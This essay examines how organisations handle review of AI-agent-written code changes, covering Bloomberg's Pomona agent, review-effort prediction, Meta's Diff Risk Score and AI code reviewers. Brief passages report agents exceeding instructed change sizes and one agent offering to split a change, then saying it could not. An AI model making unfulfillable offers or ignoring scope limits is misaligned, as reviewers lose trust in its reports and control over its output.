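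On some days in the autumn, tests had waited more than seven hours to start. Moving the tests cut the time to run them back to minutes. This saved computing time but not reviewers' time. The number of open changes was still climbing when Lamb wrote, and he doesn't expect that to stop. The cap may have slowed the growth, but we have no comparison to show whether it did. It couldn't have stopped the growth by itself, since every new account can open three more changes.

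Lamb now reads changes that others have already approved, and often sends them back, because he suspects that some maintainers approve whatever an agent has approved. One change shrank from more than 1,200 lines to 191 before it was merged, and its effect became much easier to see. The project can make time for such close review only by declining to review other changes.

A team at Bloomberg, the financial data company, limited the supply of AI-generated changes from the start, aiming for one per day. *Pomona* (Williams, Evripiotis and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's agent, which keeps a list of small clean-up tasks, such as deleting unused code, and ranks them by how much they would help and how easy they would be to review. It then writes a change for the top task. A team member started each run by hand.

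Over three months, Pomona produced 39 changes in 55 working days, and the team merged 32 of them (82%). Half of all the changes were merged or rejected within about two and a quarter hours. Four of the seven rejected changes were duplicates, created when someone ran Pomona again before anyone had reviewed its previous change. Pomona now skips any task that an open change already covers.

The instructions asked for changes of about 10 lines, but the median was 37 and the largest was 168. The team has since added an automatic check that rejects changes over 100 lines. Like the 10-line instruction, a project's "do not contribute" notice in a file for agents works only if the agents comply.

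The acceptance rate is weak evidence of how well Pomona would do on harder work. Two-thirds of its changes fixed violations that a style checker had found, and reviewers merged 25 of the 32 with no comment beyond the approval. Several of the paper's authors also work at Bloomberg. The median Pomona change was exactly as long as the median piece of slop, so small size doesn't explain the success. The more important difference is probably that the team requesting the changes also had to review them, so it could stop requesting more if the queue grew. DataFusion's maintainers have no such control over strangers, who do almost none of the reviewing.

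Even under these favourable conditions, the team didn't want more than one change a day. Williams and colleagues surveyed 12 other Bloomberg engineers, and eight said they would review two or three a week.

### Predicting review effort at submission

Software could also estimate how much work a change will cause before anyone opens it. *Early-Stage Prediction* does this for agent-written changes with a model that predicts whether a change will fall in the top fifth by total reviews and comments. Its inputs include the number of added and deleted lines, the number and types of files, the length of the description, and whether the description sets out a plan. The model uses LightGBM, an algorithm that builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

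The paper reports the model's *AUC*, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen high-effort change above a randomly chosen change from the rest. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The model scored 0.96 when it was trained on earlier changes and tested on later ones, but size alone scored 0.93. On projects the model hadn't seen, it scored 0.83 and size alone scored only 0.65. A company that trains a model on its own history might therefore do well with little more than a line count, while a model for unfamiliar code needs the other inputs.

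The high scores may partly reflect easy cases, because more than a quarter of the changes were merged within a minute, which left almost no time for comments. The model also missed a group of small changes that looked safe but stalled because the agent couldn't handle a reviewer's subjective feedback.

In *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the amount of review effort for changes by both people and agents. They used similar inputs, plus details such as a project's popularity and the time of day, and two tree-based methods, random forests and gradient boosting. The results were much weaker. Their models explained 20% of the variation in the number of review comments and 12% of the variation in time to merge, with an average error of 24 hours. Predicting an amount is harder than identifying the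 fifth of changes that need the most effort. Time to merge also depends on who is free that day, which can't be determined from the change.

Neither study tested whether a model trained on people's changes would work on agents' changes. *Early-Stage Prediction* covers only agents' changes, although its model's scores held up on an agent left out of training. Pansuriya and colleagues found similar errors for human and agent authors, but they didn't train on one group and test on the other. Their best model for predicting which changes would be accepted barely beat the rule "predict that everything is accepted" on the main score (0.958 against 0.957). It ranked changes somewhat better than chance, with an AUC of 0.68. They recommend using such predictions only as advice.

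A team could reasonably use an effort score to return a sprawling change to its author with a request to split it or supply a plan. It shouldn't use a low score to approve a change with little review, although *Early-Stage Prediction* suggests doing so for simple fixes. If an agent deletes one line that checks whether a customer may see an invoice, a reviewer might read the change in a minute and approve it without comment. Because the model measures effort by counting reviews and comments, this dangerous change becomes an example of a low-effort one. The more often reviewers miss such problems, the more confidently the model will predict that similar changes need little attention.

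### Whether screening is fair to contributors

The main objection to these controls is that they keep out the newcomers whom open-source projects need to replace departing maintainers. Afroz and colleagues examined 294 popular projects and compared their 2025 results with a projection from 2023 and 2024 trends. People who sent a project only one change had 18% less success in getting it merged than projected, compared with 1% less for all contributors together. Afroz and colleagues warn that a project can look stable while its supply of future contributors shrinks.

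That 18% doesn't measure how much harm screening did. One-time contributors may have sent worse changes in 2025, in which case maintainers were right to merge fewer of them. The study didn't observe who used AI or which projects had adopted filters, and other things changed that year too. It does show that outsiders' chances of getting a change merged fell, which is a reason to measure how filters affect good contributions. Hora and colleagues say nobody has measured this yet.

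Screening may also penalize authors for disclosing their use of AI, since they can expect a more suspicious reading than authors who don't disclose it. Nearly half of the policies require disclosure, yet only 14% of the authors in the slop dataset disclosed AI use when they submitted. The Deno project, which makes a platform for running JavaScript, tries to correct this by promising no penalty for using AI and rejecting changes where it suspects undisclosed use. That helps only if maintainers can recognize undisclosed use, and they often seem to be guessing. In 117 cases, the only reason maintainers gave was that a change looked AI-generated, and in 82 they cited the author's profile, for example because the account was new. Only 4% of authors protested, but newcomers who feel wrongly accused may leave without protesting.

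Maintainers reply that they extended the old courtesy in return for contributors' work. Lamb felt he owed people a careful review because they had put work into their changes, and he no longer feels that about changes that took almost no work. The reviewers in the survey by Rahman and colleagues reasoned similarly. Most didn't object to AI as such. They thought stricter treatment was fair when an author hadn't tested or understood the code, and some offered ordinary help to anyone who had.

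The survey results also suggest a way to screen changes without relying on reputation. If a newcomer's change looked like careless AI output, 56% of respondents would ask the author to demonstrate understanding before reviewing it, and only 13% would close a change because it seemed to be unedited AI output. More than 80% gave great weight to how a newcomer responds to feedback and to evidence of testing, while only 23% gave great weight to an active GitHub profile. A newcomer can respond well to feedback and show evidence of testing on a first change, but can do nothing to satisfy a rule based on account age, so the maintainers' answers support rules about conduct much better than rules about who someone is.

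Rahman and colleagues conclude that a fair filter should tell authors what is missing and how to try again. Maintainers often don't do this. They gave no reason for 439 of the slop changes, though two projects accounted for 339 of these. Closing changes is also far more common in written policies than in the survey answers. Projects under heavy load may be harsher than individual reviewers would like, or respondents may have described themselves as kinder than they are. The survey asked only reviewers, so it can't show whether the people they turned away thought the process was fair.

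Contributors whose changes do reach a reviewer may still learn less from the review. Of the 195 respondents who gave usable answers about how they communicate, 28% described reviews of AI-written changes as more blunt or checklist-like, with less teaching. Some had stopped writing long explanations until a newcomer showed that they understood the change. That makes sense if the contributor would only feed the comments back to an agent, but it also denies explanations to beginners who used AI and wanted to learn.

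Rahman and colleagues use the term *reviewability debt* for the work an author leaves to the reviewer, such as explaining why the change is needed or checking that it works. Many reviewers want someone to take responsibility for that work before they begin. About 42% look for evidence that a known person will maintain the code after it is merged. One respondent refuses to treat a mostly AI-generated change as ready if nobody can explain it. Having a responsible person gives the team someone to ask when the code fails, but it doesn't prove that the person has read the change. Asking authors to explain their reasoning during the review is a stronger check. Afroz and colleagues recommend it, but leave open how quickly agents will learn to give convincing answers.

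## Predicting which changes will cause harm

A one-line change can be quick to read but dangerous to merge, so an organisation needs to estimate harm itself, the $p$ in the ranking rule, and not only review effort. Researchers have been making such estimates for over 20 years. They call the task *just-in-time defect prediction* because the estimate is made when the author submits the change.

### From counting lines to reading code

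The early models used numbers from the project's records, not an analysis of what the code did. These numbers included how many lines and files a change touched, how often those files had caused trouble before, and how much experience the author had with them. Kamei and colleagues used models of this kind.

*Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) explains why such crude numbers work. Many failures happen because a programmer can't foresee everything a change will affect. A change to many files has more connections to get wrong, and a newcomer knows fewer of them. Harm is also concentrated in a few files. The paper cites an earlier finding that 1% of a project's files were involved in more than 60% of the defects customers reported.

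These models can't distinguish a rewritten function from an added comment in the same fragile file, so researchers began training neural networks on the text of the change. An early one, DeepJIT, took the code and the author's description as input. Later ones started from language models already trained on large amounts of code.

A good prediction score alone doesn't show that a model understands the logic of a code change. *ReDef* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trained four code models to spot defective changes, then tested them on distorted versions, for example with the added and deleted lines swapped. That swap turns a change that introduces a bug into one that removes it, so a model that understood the code should have done much worse. The models did about as well as before, and the paper concluded that they were relying on superficial cues. All four are small or old by the standards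 of late 2026, and current models may do better.

### Building a score

Meta's Diff Risk Score is the best-documented score in industrial use. Meta stopped most changes from merging during periods such as Black Friday, when failures would be especially costly. These *code freezes* also held up thousands of harmless changes, so Meta developed the score to block only the risky ones.

The first step in building a score is to choose which harm to predict. Meta chose severe incidents, which include outages and serious privacy, security and billing problems. A broader target, such as any change that later needs a bug fix, would provide far more examples to learn from, but most would be trivial.

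Someone then has to trace each incident to the change that caused it. Meta investigates every severe incident and records what triggered it. Most researchers have no such records, so they work backwards from bug fixes, as Kononenko and colleagues did at Mozilla. This method is called SZZ, after its three inventors.

The next step is to extract *features*, the measurements the model will use. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) lists the features in Meta's production model at the time. They include the number of files in the change, the share of each file that it alters, the programming language, and the author's number of past changes. They also include whether any file or folder involved had contributed to an earlier incident, and whether the code belongs to a critical service. Meta's engineers chose about a dozen features from nearly 100 candidates, partly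 because developers could understand them.

Training finds the weights that best separate past harmful changes from harmless ones. Meta used *logistic regression*, which multiplies each feature $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds up the results, and squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_0 + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n)}}$$

A fair test of the model uses only changes made after those in its training data, because in practice it will always be predicting whether new changes will cause harm.

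The raw score means little to most people, so Meta converts it to a percentile. To find the cut-off for the riskiest 10%, its engineers run the model on three to six months of past changes and find the score that 10% of them exceed. The organisation can then choose different thresholds for different periods. Abreu and colleagues describe blocking the riskiest 5% of changes at weekends, when fewer engineers are available to fix problems, and 50% in the most sensitive periods. An author whose change is blocked can wait, or give a reason to merge it anyway.

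### What Meta's score has caught

Before Meta had a statistical model, it asked experts to list the folders where changes were most dangerous. Mockus and colleagues found that blocking changes to those folders would have stopped 27.3% of all changes and caught 38% of the ones that caused incidents. Blocking the same number at random would have caught 27.3%, so the lists were only modestly better than chance. A model that scored files would have caught 56%, and one that scored whole changes would have caught 60.8%. By far the strongest predictor in the whole-change model was whether the change touched a file involved in an earlier incident.

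Meta used the change model in its winter 2023 freeze and blocked only 16% of changes. Compared with the previous winter, 42% more changes merged and there were 52% fewer incidents. Mockus and colleagues call this "enormously effective", but there was no comparison group, and the two winters differed in many other ways. The results suggest that the old freezes blocked many changes that were safe to merge.

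Abreu and colleagues then tested whether language models could do better. Their test set had 181,052 changes from July to October 2023, of which about 305 (0.17%) caused incidents. The table shows the share of incidents each model caught when it flagged the riskiest 5%, 10% or 50% of changes.

| Model | 5% flagged | 10% flagged | 50% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, then in production | 18.7% | 27.9% | 84.6% |
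| StarBERT, an older type of language model, trained on past incidents | 11.5% | 23.6% | 68.9% |
| iCodeLlama-34B, without risk training | 10.8% | 18.0% | 69.2% |
| iCodeLlama-34B, trained on past incidents | 23.6% | 35.7% | 83.0% |
| iDiffLlama-13B, without risk training | 12.1% | 22.6% | 75.7% |
| iDiffLlama-13B, trained on past incidents | 26.2% | 42.3% | 88.5% |

StarBERT did worse than a regression on a dozen hand-picked features, even though Meta had trained it on past incidents. The two larger models also did worse than the regression without such training, but with it they caught more incidents when 5% or 10% of changes were flagged. To train them, Meta gave each model the title, test plan and code of past changes, with each change followed by a 1 if it had caused an incident and a 0 if it hadn't. To score a new change, the model estimates the probability that the next symbol is a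 1. The smaller of the two did best, probably because it had also been trained on how Meta's code changes over time. It kept most of its advantage in a second part of the company that it hadn't been trained on, where it caught 39.4% of incidents with 10% of changes flagged, compared with 26.3% for the regression.

The 42.3% figure has a margin of error of five or six points because it is based on only 305 incidents. The lead over logistic regression is too large to be chance, but it nearly disappears when the models flag half of all changes. A company that already reviews half its changes would therefore gain little from the more expensive model.

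In 2026, Adams and colleagues described the score as optimised to catch as many incident-causing changes as possible at a given flagging rate, "for example, flagging 10% of diffs while catching 60%". The paper gives the 60% only as an example of what the score is optimised for, without test data, though others may quote it as a result. The best figure with a published test is still the 42.3%. Meta has since moved to larger models, so 60% may be realistic by now. If it isn't, the earlier worked example, which also assumed 60%, overstated the benefit of triage. At 42%, the experts in that example would catch about two harmful changes a week instead of three.

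Meta (2025) reported 19 uses for its risk tools, including choosing which tests to run and which reviewers to ask. It also reported that more than 10,000 changes merged during one sensitive period in 2024 with "minimal production impact", but didn't give the number of incidents.

### Why most flagged changes are harmless

Suppose a company merges 10,000 changes, and 20 of them will cause incidents. That is two in a thousand, about the rate at Meta. A score that catches 60% of them by flagging 10% produces this:

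| | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12 | 988 | 1.2% |
| Not flagged | 8 | 8,992 | 0.09% |

In this example, a flagged change is about 13 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, but nearly 99% of flagged changes are harmless. Even if the score were perfect and all 20 harmful changes were among the 1,000 flagged, 98% of the flags would be false alarms. The measured results at Meta were a little worse than in this example. Flagging 10% of the 2023 test set would have caught about 129 incidents among 18,105 flagged changes, or one in 140.

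The score can still be useful. If experts spend half an hour on each of the 1,000 flagged changes and catch half of the harmful ones, they prevent six incidents in 500 hours, or one for every 83 hours. This is worthwhile if preventing a severe incident is worth more to the company than about two weeks of an expert's time. Reviewing 1,000 randomly chosen changes in the same way would prevent only one incident.

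The score is hard to present to engineers because a warning that "this change is dangerous" would be wrong 139 times out of 140, and they would soon stop listening. "This change is about four times as risky as average" would be more accurate, and reviewers could hear it every day without losing trust in the score.

### Prime Video's figures and an open-source tool

Amazon's streaming service, Prime Video, also freezes changes during big events such as live football. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) describes a risk score built for Prime Video. The score uses no information about a change's author or the project's history, so that it can work on new projects and doesn't rate individual staff. A language model reads each change and fills in measurements such as the number of functions and how deeply the code's conditions are nested, while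 standard tools count style violations. XGBoost, another method built on small decision trees, turns the measurements and counts into a prediction.

The paper's summary reports an average *recall* of 0.83, meaning the model flagged 83% of risky changes, and an average F1 of 0.81. F1 combines recall with *precision*, the share of flagged changes that were risky, and is high only when both are high. The averages cover two datasets, Prime Video's own changes and a public one from the Apache open-source projects. On Prime Video's changes alone, recall was 0.79, precision 0.93 and F1 0.85.

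These results can't be compared with Meta's, although they look far better. Prime Video's data had 149 risky changes and 2,831 safe ones, so 5% were risky, about 30 times the rate in Meta's test. By my arithmetic, the model flagged about 127 changes, of which 9 or 10 were false alarms. If it made mistakes at the same rates on 100,000 changes with Meta's incident rate, it would catch 134 of the 170 harmful ones and raise about 330 false alarms. Precision would fall from 93% to 29%, and F1 from 0.85 to 0.42, even though the model would be just as good at telling risky changes from safe ones.

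The tests also differed in difficulty. Meta tested on later changes than it trained on, while Kurup and colleagues split theirs at random, so their model could train on changes made after the ones it was tested on. The model may also have learned to recognise particular files, because many of its features describe the whole file and a random split can put changes to the same file in both the training and test sets. Logistic regression scored an F1 of only 0.15 on the same features, and the gap between it and their model is large enough that I would want to see a test on later changes before trusting the result. Kurup and colleagues plan a trial during live events that would record predictions without acting on them.

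Kurup and colleagues' most surprising finding is that the number of changed lines was a noisy predictor. Their model's F1 was 0.57 when it used only measurements of how much had changed, and 0.81 when it used only measurements of the code's structure and complexity. Removing the size measurements from the full model made no real difference. At Meta, by contrast, the number of changed lines was among the strongest predictors. One possible reason is that Kurup and colleagues averaged their measurements across the files in a change, so a change that alters ten lines in each of 30 files can look like a ten-line change. Teams should probably test complexity measures, but dropping size measures would be premature.

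Smaller organisations can start from *DRS-OSS*, a free tool by Sayedsalehi, Rigby and Mockus (2025). It scores the risk of changes on GitHub with a version of Meta's Llama model and posts the result as a comment. A team can retrain it on its own history, though training the supplied model took about two weeks on one graphics processor. Their paper reports that, among the latest tenth of 106,674 changes from Apache projects, the 10% scored as riskiest included 50.3% of those that introduced bugs, and the riskiest 30% included 86.4%.

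Bug-introducing changes are a much broader category than changes that cause severe incidents, and they made up 26% of the whole dataset, so the 50.3% isn't comparable with Meta's 42.3%. The published figures are also inconsistent. The reported precision, recall and accuracy imply that about 19% of the test changes introduced bugs, so the riskiest 5% of changes could contain at most 26% of the bug-introducing ones, but the paper reports 31.5%. The Llama model's training data may also have included some of this code, as Sayedsalehi and colleagues acknowledge. A team should measure the tool's accuracy on its own changes before adopting it.

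### Showing reviewers where the risk is

A risk score does not show which part of a change to worry about. Liu, Jabre and colleagues (2026), in *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes*, tried to highlight the risky parts using *attention weights*, numbers in a language model that show how heavily it draws on each piece of its input. They added up the weights for each *hunk*, a block of neighbouring changed lines, and highlighted the two hunks with the highest totals.

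To test this, engineers marked the lines that had caused real outages. The two highlighted hunks included at least one of those lines in 53.85% of changes, while covering 26% of the changed lines on average. Random highlighting would presumably have done about half as well. The sample seems to have been very small, since 53.85% is 14/26 and nearly all the other reported percentages are also multiples of 1/26.

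Of the 55 responses from engineers who tried the highlights, 48 were negative, though one person may have left several. Engineers complained about highlighted test files, machine-generated code and boilerplate. Attention also doesn't show whether a highlighted line raised or lowered the model's predicted risk. Liu and colleagues treat the feedback as help with debugging rather than a verdict, which is fair because the group was small and chose to respond. But a reviewer who trusts the highlights could skip the hunk that matters in nearly half of harmful changes.

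Meta's warnings also suggest ways to lower a change's risk score, such as writing a fuller test plan, splitting the change or adding a reviewer. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial on more than 15,000 changes from the riskiest 5%. In the treatment group, the system added a recommended reviewer and asked authors for a reason if they tried to merge without resolving the warning. Reviewers commented more, authors revised more, and the share of changes whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.56%. Reviewing time rose by only 0.45%.

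An author can lower a change's score by padding the test plan without testing anything more, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean a safer change. Incidents would be a better measure, but at the 2023 rate, only about 130 of 15,000 changes from the riskiest 5% would cause one, too few to reveal a modest improvement. For now, the trial is good evidence that flagging a change affects how people review it.

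### Harms that the labels miss

A model can learn only from harm that someone has recorded and traced to the right change. Nam and colleagues cite research showing that only about half of the changes the SZZ algorithm identified as causing bugs were responsible for them. They tried to get more accurate labels from reverts, because a revert identifies the change it undoes. They discarded about half of the 6,257 candidates, mostly because the engineers hadn't said clearly why they reverted the change. Reverts also made up only about 13% of the fixes in the projects they studied, so this method makes the labels more accurate but misses most defects.

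Meta's incident investigations avoid much of this guesswork, but they have gaps too. Adams and colleagues note that engineers can fix a fault without declaring an incident, and that it's hard to tell which change caused a fault when several merge close together. A change also counts as safe in the training data if it contains a security hole that nobody has found, or a design that will make the code harder to maintain in two years. The model therefore learns to rate such changes as safe, and experts can't correct it if they stop reading them.

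Review also distorts the labels. In Meta's model, changes with more reviewers and better-tested files appeared more likely to cause incidents. This is because engineers give extra scrutiny to changes they already suspect, and some of those changes fail anyway. Mockus and colleagues couldn't deploy a model that seemed to give people a reason to review less, so they chose different features that predicted about as well.

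A related problem, which matters more for triage, is that the ranking rule needs the risk of a change *without* expert review, but the records mostly show the risk that remains after it. Choosing different features doesn't solve this. Suppose 5% of changes to a company's payment code would cause an incident if nobody reviewed them, but experts catch four out of five of these. Only 1% of changes then cause incidents, so a model trained on the records will estimate the risk at 1%. If the company stops reviewing payment changes because of this estimate, the risk goes back up to 5%. The gap between the two risks is widest where expert review prevents the most incidents.

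A company could partly correct for this by labelling changes as harmful when reviewers stopped them for a serious defect. Reviewers would have to record why they asked for a revision, and the labels would still miss defects that authors fixed in conversation with reviewers. The score also affects its own future training data, because when a change is blocked by its score and the author rewrites it, nobody finds out whether the original would have failed.

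### Whether the scores work on agents' changes

Meta's published test used changes from 2022 and 2023, before agents wrote much code. Abreu and colleagues warned that the model might get worse over time and need retraining. Kurup and colleagues say their features still apply to AI-generated code because the features describe the change and not its author, but they didn't test this.

A direct test would train a model on human-written changes and measure how many harmful agent-written changes it catches. Pansuriya and colleagues compared models on human-written, agent-written and mixed sets of changes, but the models predicted acceptance and review effort, which are weak indicators of harm. Meta uses its score on agent-written changes, but together with several other checks, so the results don't show how well the score works alone.

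There is better evidence that the inputs have shifted. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' changes on GitHub differ from people's most clearly in how many files they touch and how they divide the work into saved edits, and relatively little in the number of lines. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that 34% of 41 edits by an agent called OpenHands added more than 100 lines, compared with 24% of 58 edits by people in the same projects. If a company keeps a cut-off calculated from older, mostly human changes, a shift like this could make the score flag far more than the intended 10%.

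Author experience is an even more doubtful input. When an engineer submits an agent's work, the model uses the engineer's experience with the file, though the engineer may not have read the change. An agent with its own account may have thousands of past changes and would then count as a highly experienced author. These errors may not affect predictions much, since experience added little to Meta's change model once the other features were included.

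Agents' changes don't seem to be worse on average. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bugs back to merged changes and found that agents' changes were slightly less likely than people's to have introduced one. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* reports that edits by Anthropic's Claude Code were reverted 32% less often than people's. It also found that agents made a smaller share of the edits that came just before a human bug fix to the same file than of all edits. However, agents may be getting easier tasks, and the last comparison leaves out bugs that agents fixed.

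The same characteristics can signal different risks in human and AI-generated changes, even if the average risk is similar. A 300-line change from a person might be a difficult new feature, while one from an agent might be the same small clean-up repeated 100 times. A model trained on human changes would then fill the 10% of changes it flags with harmless clean-ups and push out riskier human changes. It could also give a low score to a small, tidy change in which the agent misinterpreted the task.

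A company with good incident records could check this fairly easily by measuring recall separately for agents' and people's changes at the same flagging rate, and comparing the two groups' incident rates within each band of scores. Because incidents are so rare, it might need a year of data, and the agents would have changed again by then.

### Ranking well and being calibrated

A score can rank changes well and still be badly calibrated. Because incidents are so rare, Abreu and colleagues rebalanced the training data for Meta's model until it had only five harmless changes for each harmful one. A model trained on data where one change in six is harmful will tend to overstate the risk when the actual rate is one in 500. The ranking can still be good, and their test measured only the ranking.

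If 0.2% of changes cause an incident, a model that gives every change a 0.2% chance of causing one is calibrated, but it can't help anyone choose which changes to review.

It's often possible to correct the probabilities afterwards. *Platt scaling*, one of the two methods that Shahini and colleagues tested, takes the model's raw output $q$ and fits two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, on changes that the model didn't train on:

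$$p_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha q + \beta)}}$$

As long as $\alpha$ is positive, a higher raw output still gives a higher probability, so the order stays the same. This correction helped the two worst-calibrated models. The other method, which adjusts only one number, gave mixed results.

A team that wants experts to read the riskiest 10% of changes needs only a good ranking. Calibration matters if the team uses the full ranking rule, which multiplies the risk by the size of the loss. It also matters when a company compares scores from different models, such as one for code and one for configuration settings, which Meta says are a separate large source of incidents.

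Letting changes merge without review is the most demanding use, because it depends on the actual risk among low-scoring changes. A percentile doesn't measure that risk, since half of all changes will always be in the safer half, however dangerous they are. The company has to count incidents among low-scoring changes. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 10,000 of them causes an incident, it would need to see about 30,000 in a row without one. If people reviewed those changes, the count would still not show how safe they would have been without review.

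## Whether AI reviewers save experts' time

An AI reviewer comments on a change as a colleague would, rather than scoring its risk. These tools have spread fast, reaching 84% of changes at the company He and colleagues studied, but it's much less clear that they reduce experts' work.

### What an AI reviewer receives and returns

An AI reviewer is a language model that receives the changed lines, the author's description and often the rest of the codebase. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) also gave their reviewer the bug report behind each change and let it run commands and write its own tests. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found that review agents spent about 75% of their steps reading and searching code and 8% running it. The best model in their tests took about ten minutes and cost about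 $3 per change.

The reviewer returns a list of findings. In the format that *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses to compare models, each finding gives a file and a range of lines, the type of problem, a severity from low to critical, a description, and sometimes replacement code. For the change to delivery charges, the reviewer might flag the new formula as a high-severity problem and explain that the refunds system treats the same figure as including tax. Some reviewers also give a pass-or-fail verdict. A company can block changes that fail or, as Meta does for low-risk changes, use the verdict as one of several checks before merging automatically.

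An AI reviewer's comments could save an expert's time in two ways. If they go to the author first, the author can fix faults before the expert opens the change, so the expert has fewer comments to write and fewer revisions to check. If they go to the expert, they can show where to look.

Both savings are smaller than they sound. Even before AI, most changes at Google went through at most one round of comments, so there are few later rounds to eliminate. The expert spends most of her time understanding the change, and she still has to do that after the obvious faults are gone. The remaining faults will be rarer, and people tend to miss rare things. A list of comments reduces her reading only if she trusts it enough to skip the lines that have no comments.

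The comments also take time to judge. Suppose an AI reviewer leaves six comments on a change that would take an expert 30 minutes to review, and she needs two minutes to judge each one. That takes 12 minutes, so the comments save her time only if they cut the rest of her review to less than 18 minutes. If the change's author judges the comments instead, that work takes up the author's time rather than the expert's. In the LeadDev survey that Kerner describes, 74% of respondents said a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags.

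### What happened when maintainers started using Copilot's reviewer

An AI reviewer may also attract more changes. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) followed maintainers of 3,937 open-source Python projects for two years around February 2025, when GitHub released its Copilot reviewer. People and bots submitted about 975,000 changes in that time. Copilot began to appear in the reviews of 689 maintainers at different times, while 1,902 never used it. The study used staggered difference-in-differences, as He and colleagues did.

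After adoption, each change received about 14% more comments, and each maintainer reviewed about 10% more changes. Xu and colleagues think contributors submit more when they can expect instant, predictable feedback. Copilot writes some of the comments, but a person still decides whether to merge, so every extra submission adds to that person's queue.

The averages don't show how submissions changed over time. Submissions from people jumped in the first month, then fell below the comparison group's level, while submissions from bots kept growing. Most of these bots follow fixed rules, and only 13 of the 119 were AI agents, so the study shows little about coding agents that submit under their own names. People's changes also got smaller, with about 14% fewer added lines. The number of those changes rose by about 8%, so people may have sent slightly less code in total, but maintainers had more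 changes to open.

Maintainers may also have turned on the AI reviewer because they were already getting busier, and the method can't remove an increase in work that only those maintainers experience. If the 14% includes Copilot's own comments, part of that figure is the tool's output. One of the supporting checks, which accounts for how heavily each maintainer used Copilot, is also weaker than it looks. Its estimate for human submissions is smaller than its standard error (a measure of uncertainty), yet the paper marks the result as highly significant.

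Xu and colleagues found that, at any given moment, maintainers were about 4% more likely to merge an open change from a person if Copilot had reviewed it, but about 21% less likely to merge one from a bot. The speed advantage shrank as changes got larger. People may have used Copilot on easier changes, and faster merging doesn't necessarily mean that an expert spent less time.

Other evidence that AI reviewers save time is limited. Most developers in a survey by Newman and colleagues said AI had made their reviews faster, but those who used it had no less trouble keeping up than those who didn't. In the LeadDev survey, 38% of respondents said review cycles had slowed since they adopted AI, and 25% said the cycles had sped up. The extra code from agents could explain the slowdown even if AI reviewers help.

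The clearest claim that AI reviewers save experts' time comes from a vendor. Harjot Gill, who runs the AI review company CodeRabbit, told Kerner that the company releases most of its own low-risk changes without human review. Gill gave no figures for how often those changes caused problems.

Yang and colleagues cite two less favourable studies. In a controlled experiment, expert developers who received AI reviews found more minor problems, but they didn't find a greater number of serious ones or save any time. In an industry study of 4,335 code changes, developers acted on many of the automated comments, but changes took longer to close on average.

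*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) tested whether AI can fix faults before a person looks at the code. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 programming problems, and each reviewed its own drafts and the other's without running them. Review improved GPT-5.5's drafts, but no reviewer improved on Claude working alone. Harmful reviews typically led to a rewrite that broke a working draft.

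### What people do with the comments

In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) examined 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, from 2022 to November 2025. Each conversation is a thread attached to a block of changed lines. AI agents started 56% of the threads, and about 86% of those ended after the first comment.

Reviewers can include replacement code in a comment, and the study counted a suggestion as adopted if the author used it and the change was later merged. Authors adopted 16.6% of suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from people. Because the AI reviewers made so many more, the totals look like this:

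| | AI reviewers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 88,011 | 25,673 |
| Adopted | about 14,600 | about 14,500 |
| Not adopted | about 73,400 | about 11,200 |

AI reviewers made as many suggestions that were adopted as people did, but they also made more than six times as many that nobody used. Among 383 unused AI suggestions that had drawn a reply, 29% were incorrect and 16% were unnecessary. In another 24% of cases, someone applied a different fix, so the suggestion may still have been useful.

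People often don't respond to AI reviews. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) looked at 518,000 merged changes that AI tools had reviewed and found that more than half had no human activity after the review. The logs don't show whether people read the comments and disagreed or never opened them. Comments that nobody opened took up no time, but they didn't save any either.

Agents also take up reviewers' time when they write the code. Zhong and colleagues found that conversations were 11.8% longer when people reviewed AI-written code, averaging about 1.97 comments instead of 1.76. This is close to the 9% that He and colleagues found inside a company, although Zhong and colleagues didn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes. Some of the extra discussion is with the agent itself. In one 16-turn thread, an agent offered to move some edits into a separate change,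 but when the reviewer asked where it was, the agent said it couldn't create one.

### How many known bugs AI reviewers find

An expert can safely read less only if the AI reviewer catches most of the important problems. To measure how often AI reviewers catch bugs, Yang and colleagues collected 1,000 changes with known bugs from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the merge. People found the rest later, and the researchers traced each one back to the change that introduced it. They didn't tell the AI reviewers that there was a bug, and a panel of three language models judged whether any of a reviewer's top five comments had identified it.

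The best model, Claude Opus 5 from July 2026, found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed, or 71.9% overall. Claude Opus 4.6 had found 47.7% in February. Newer models have since come out, so the current figure is probably higher.

Much of the improvement came with longer reviews. Opus 4.6 left about two comments per change and Opus 5 about six. The share of bugs found by the first comment alone rose from 36% to 42%. The longer reviews contained more of the bugs, but someone has to read them, and the benchmark doesn't measure how many of the other comments were false alarms.

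Performance fell by up to 25.5% on 800 changes from two private codebases at a large company. Fewer of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, and more required knowledge of the project. The models may also have seen some of the open-source fixes during training, but they couldn't have seen the private code. Companies should therefore expect less than 71.9% on their own code, particularly for bugs that need an expert.

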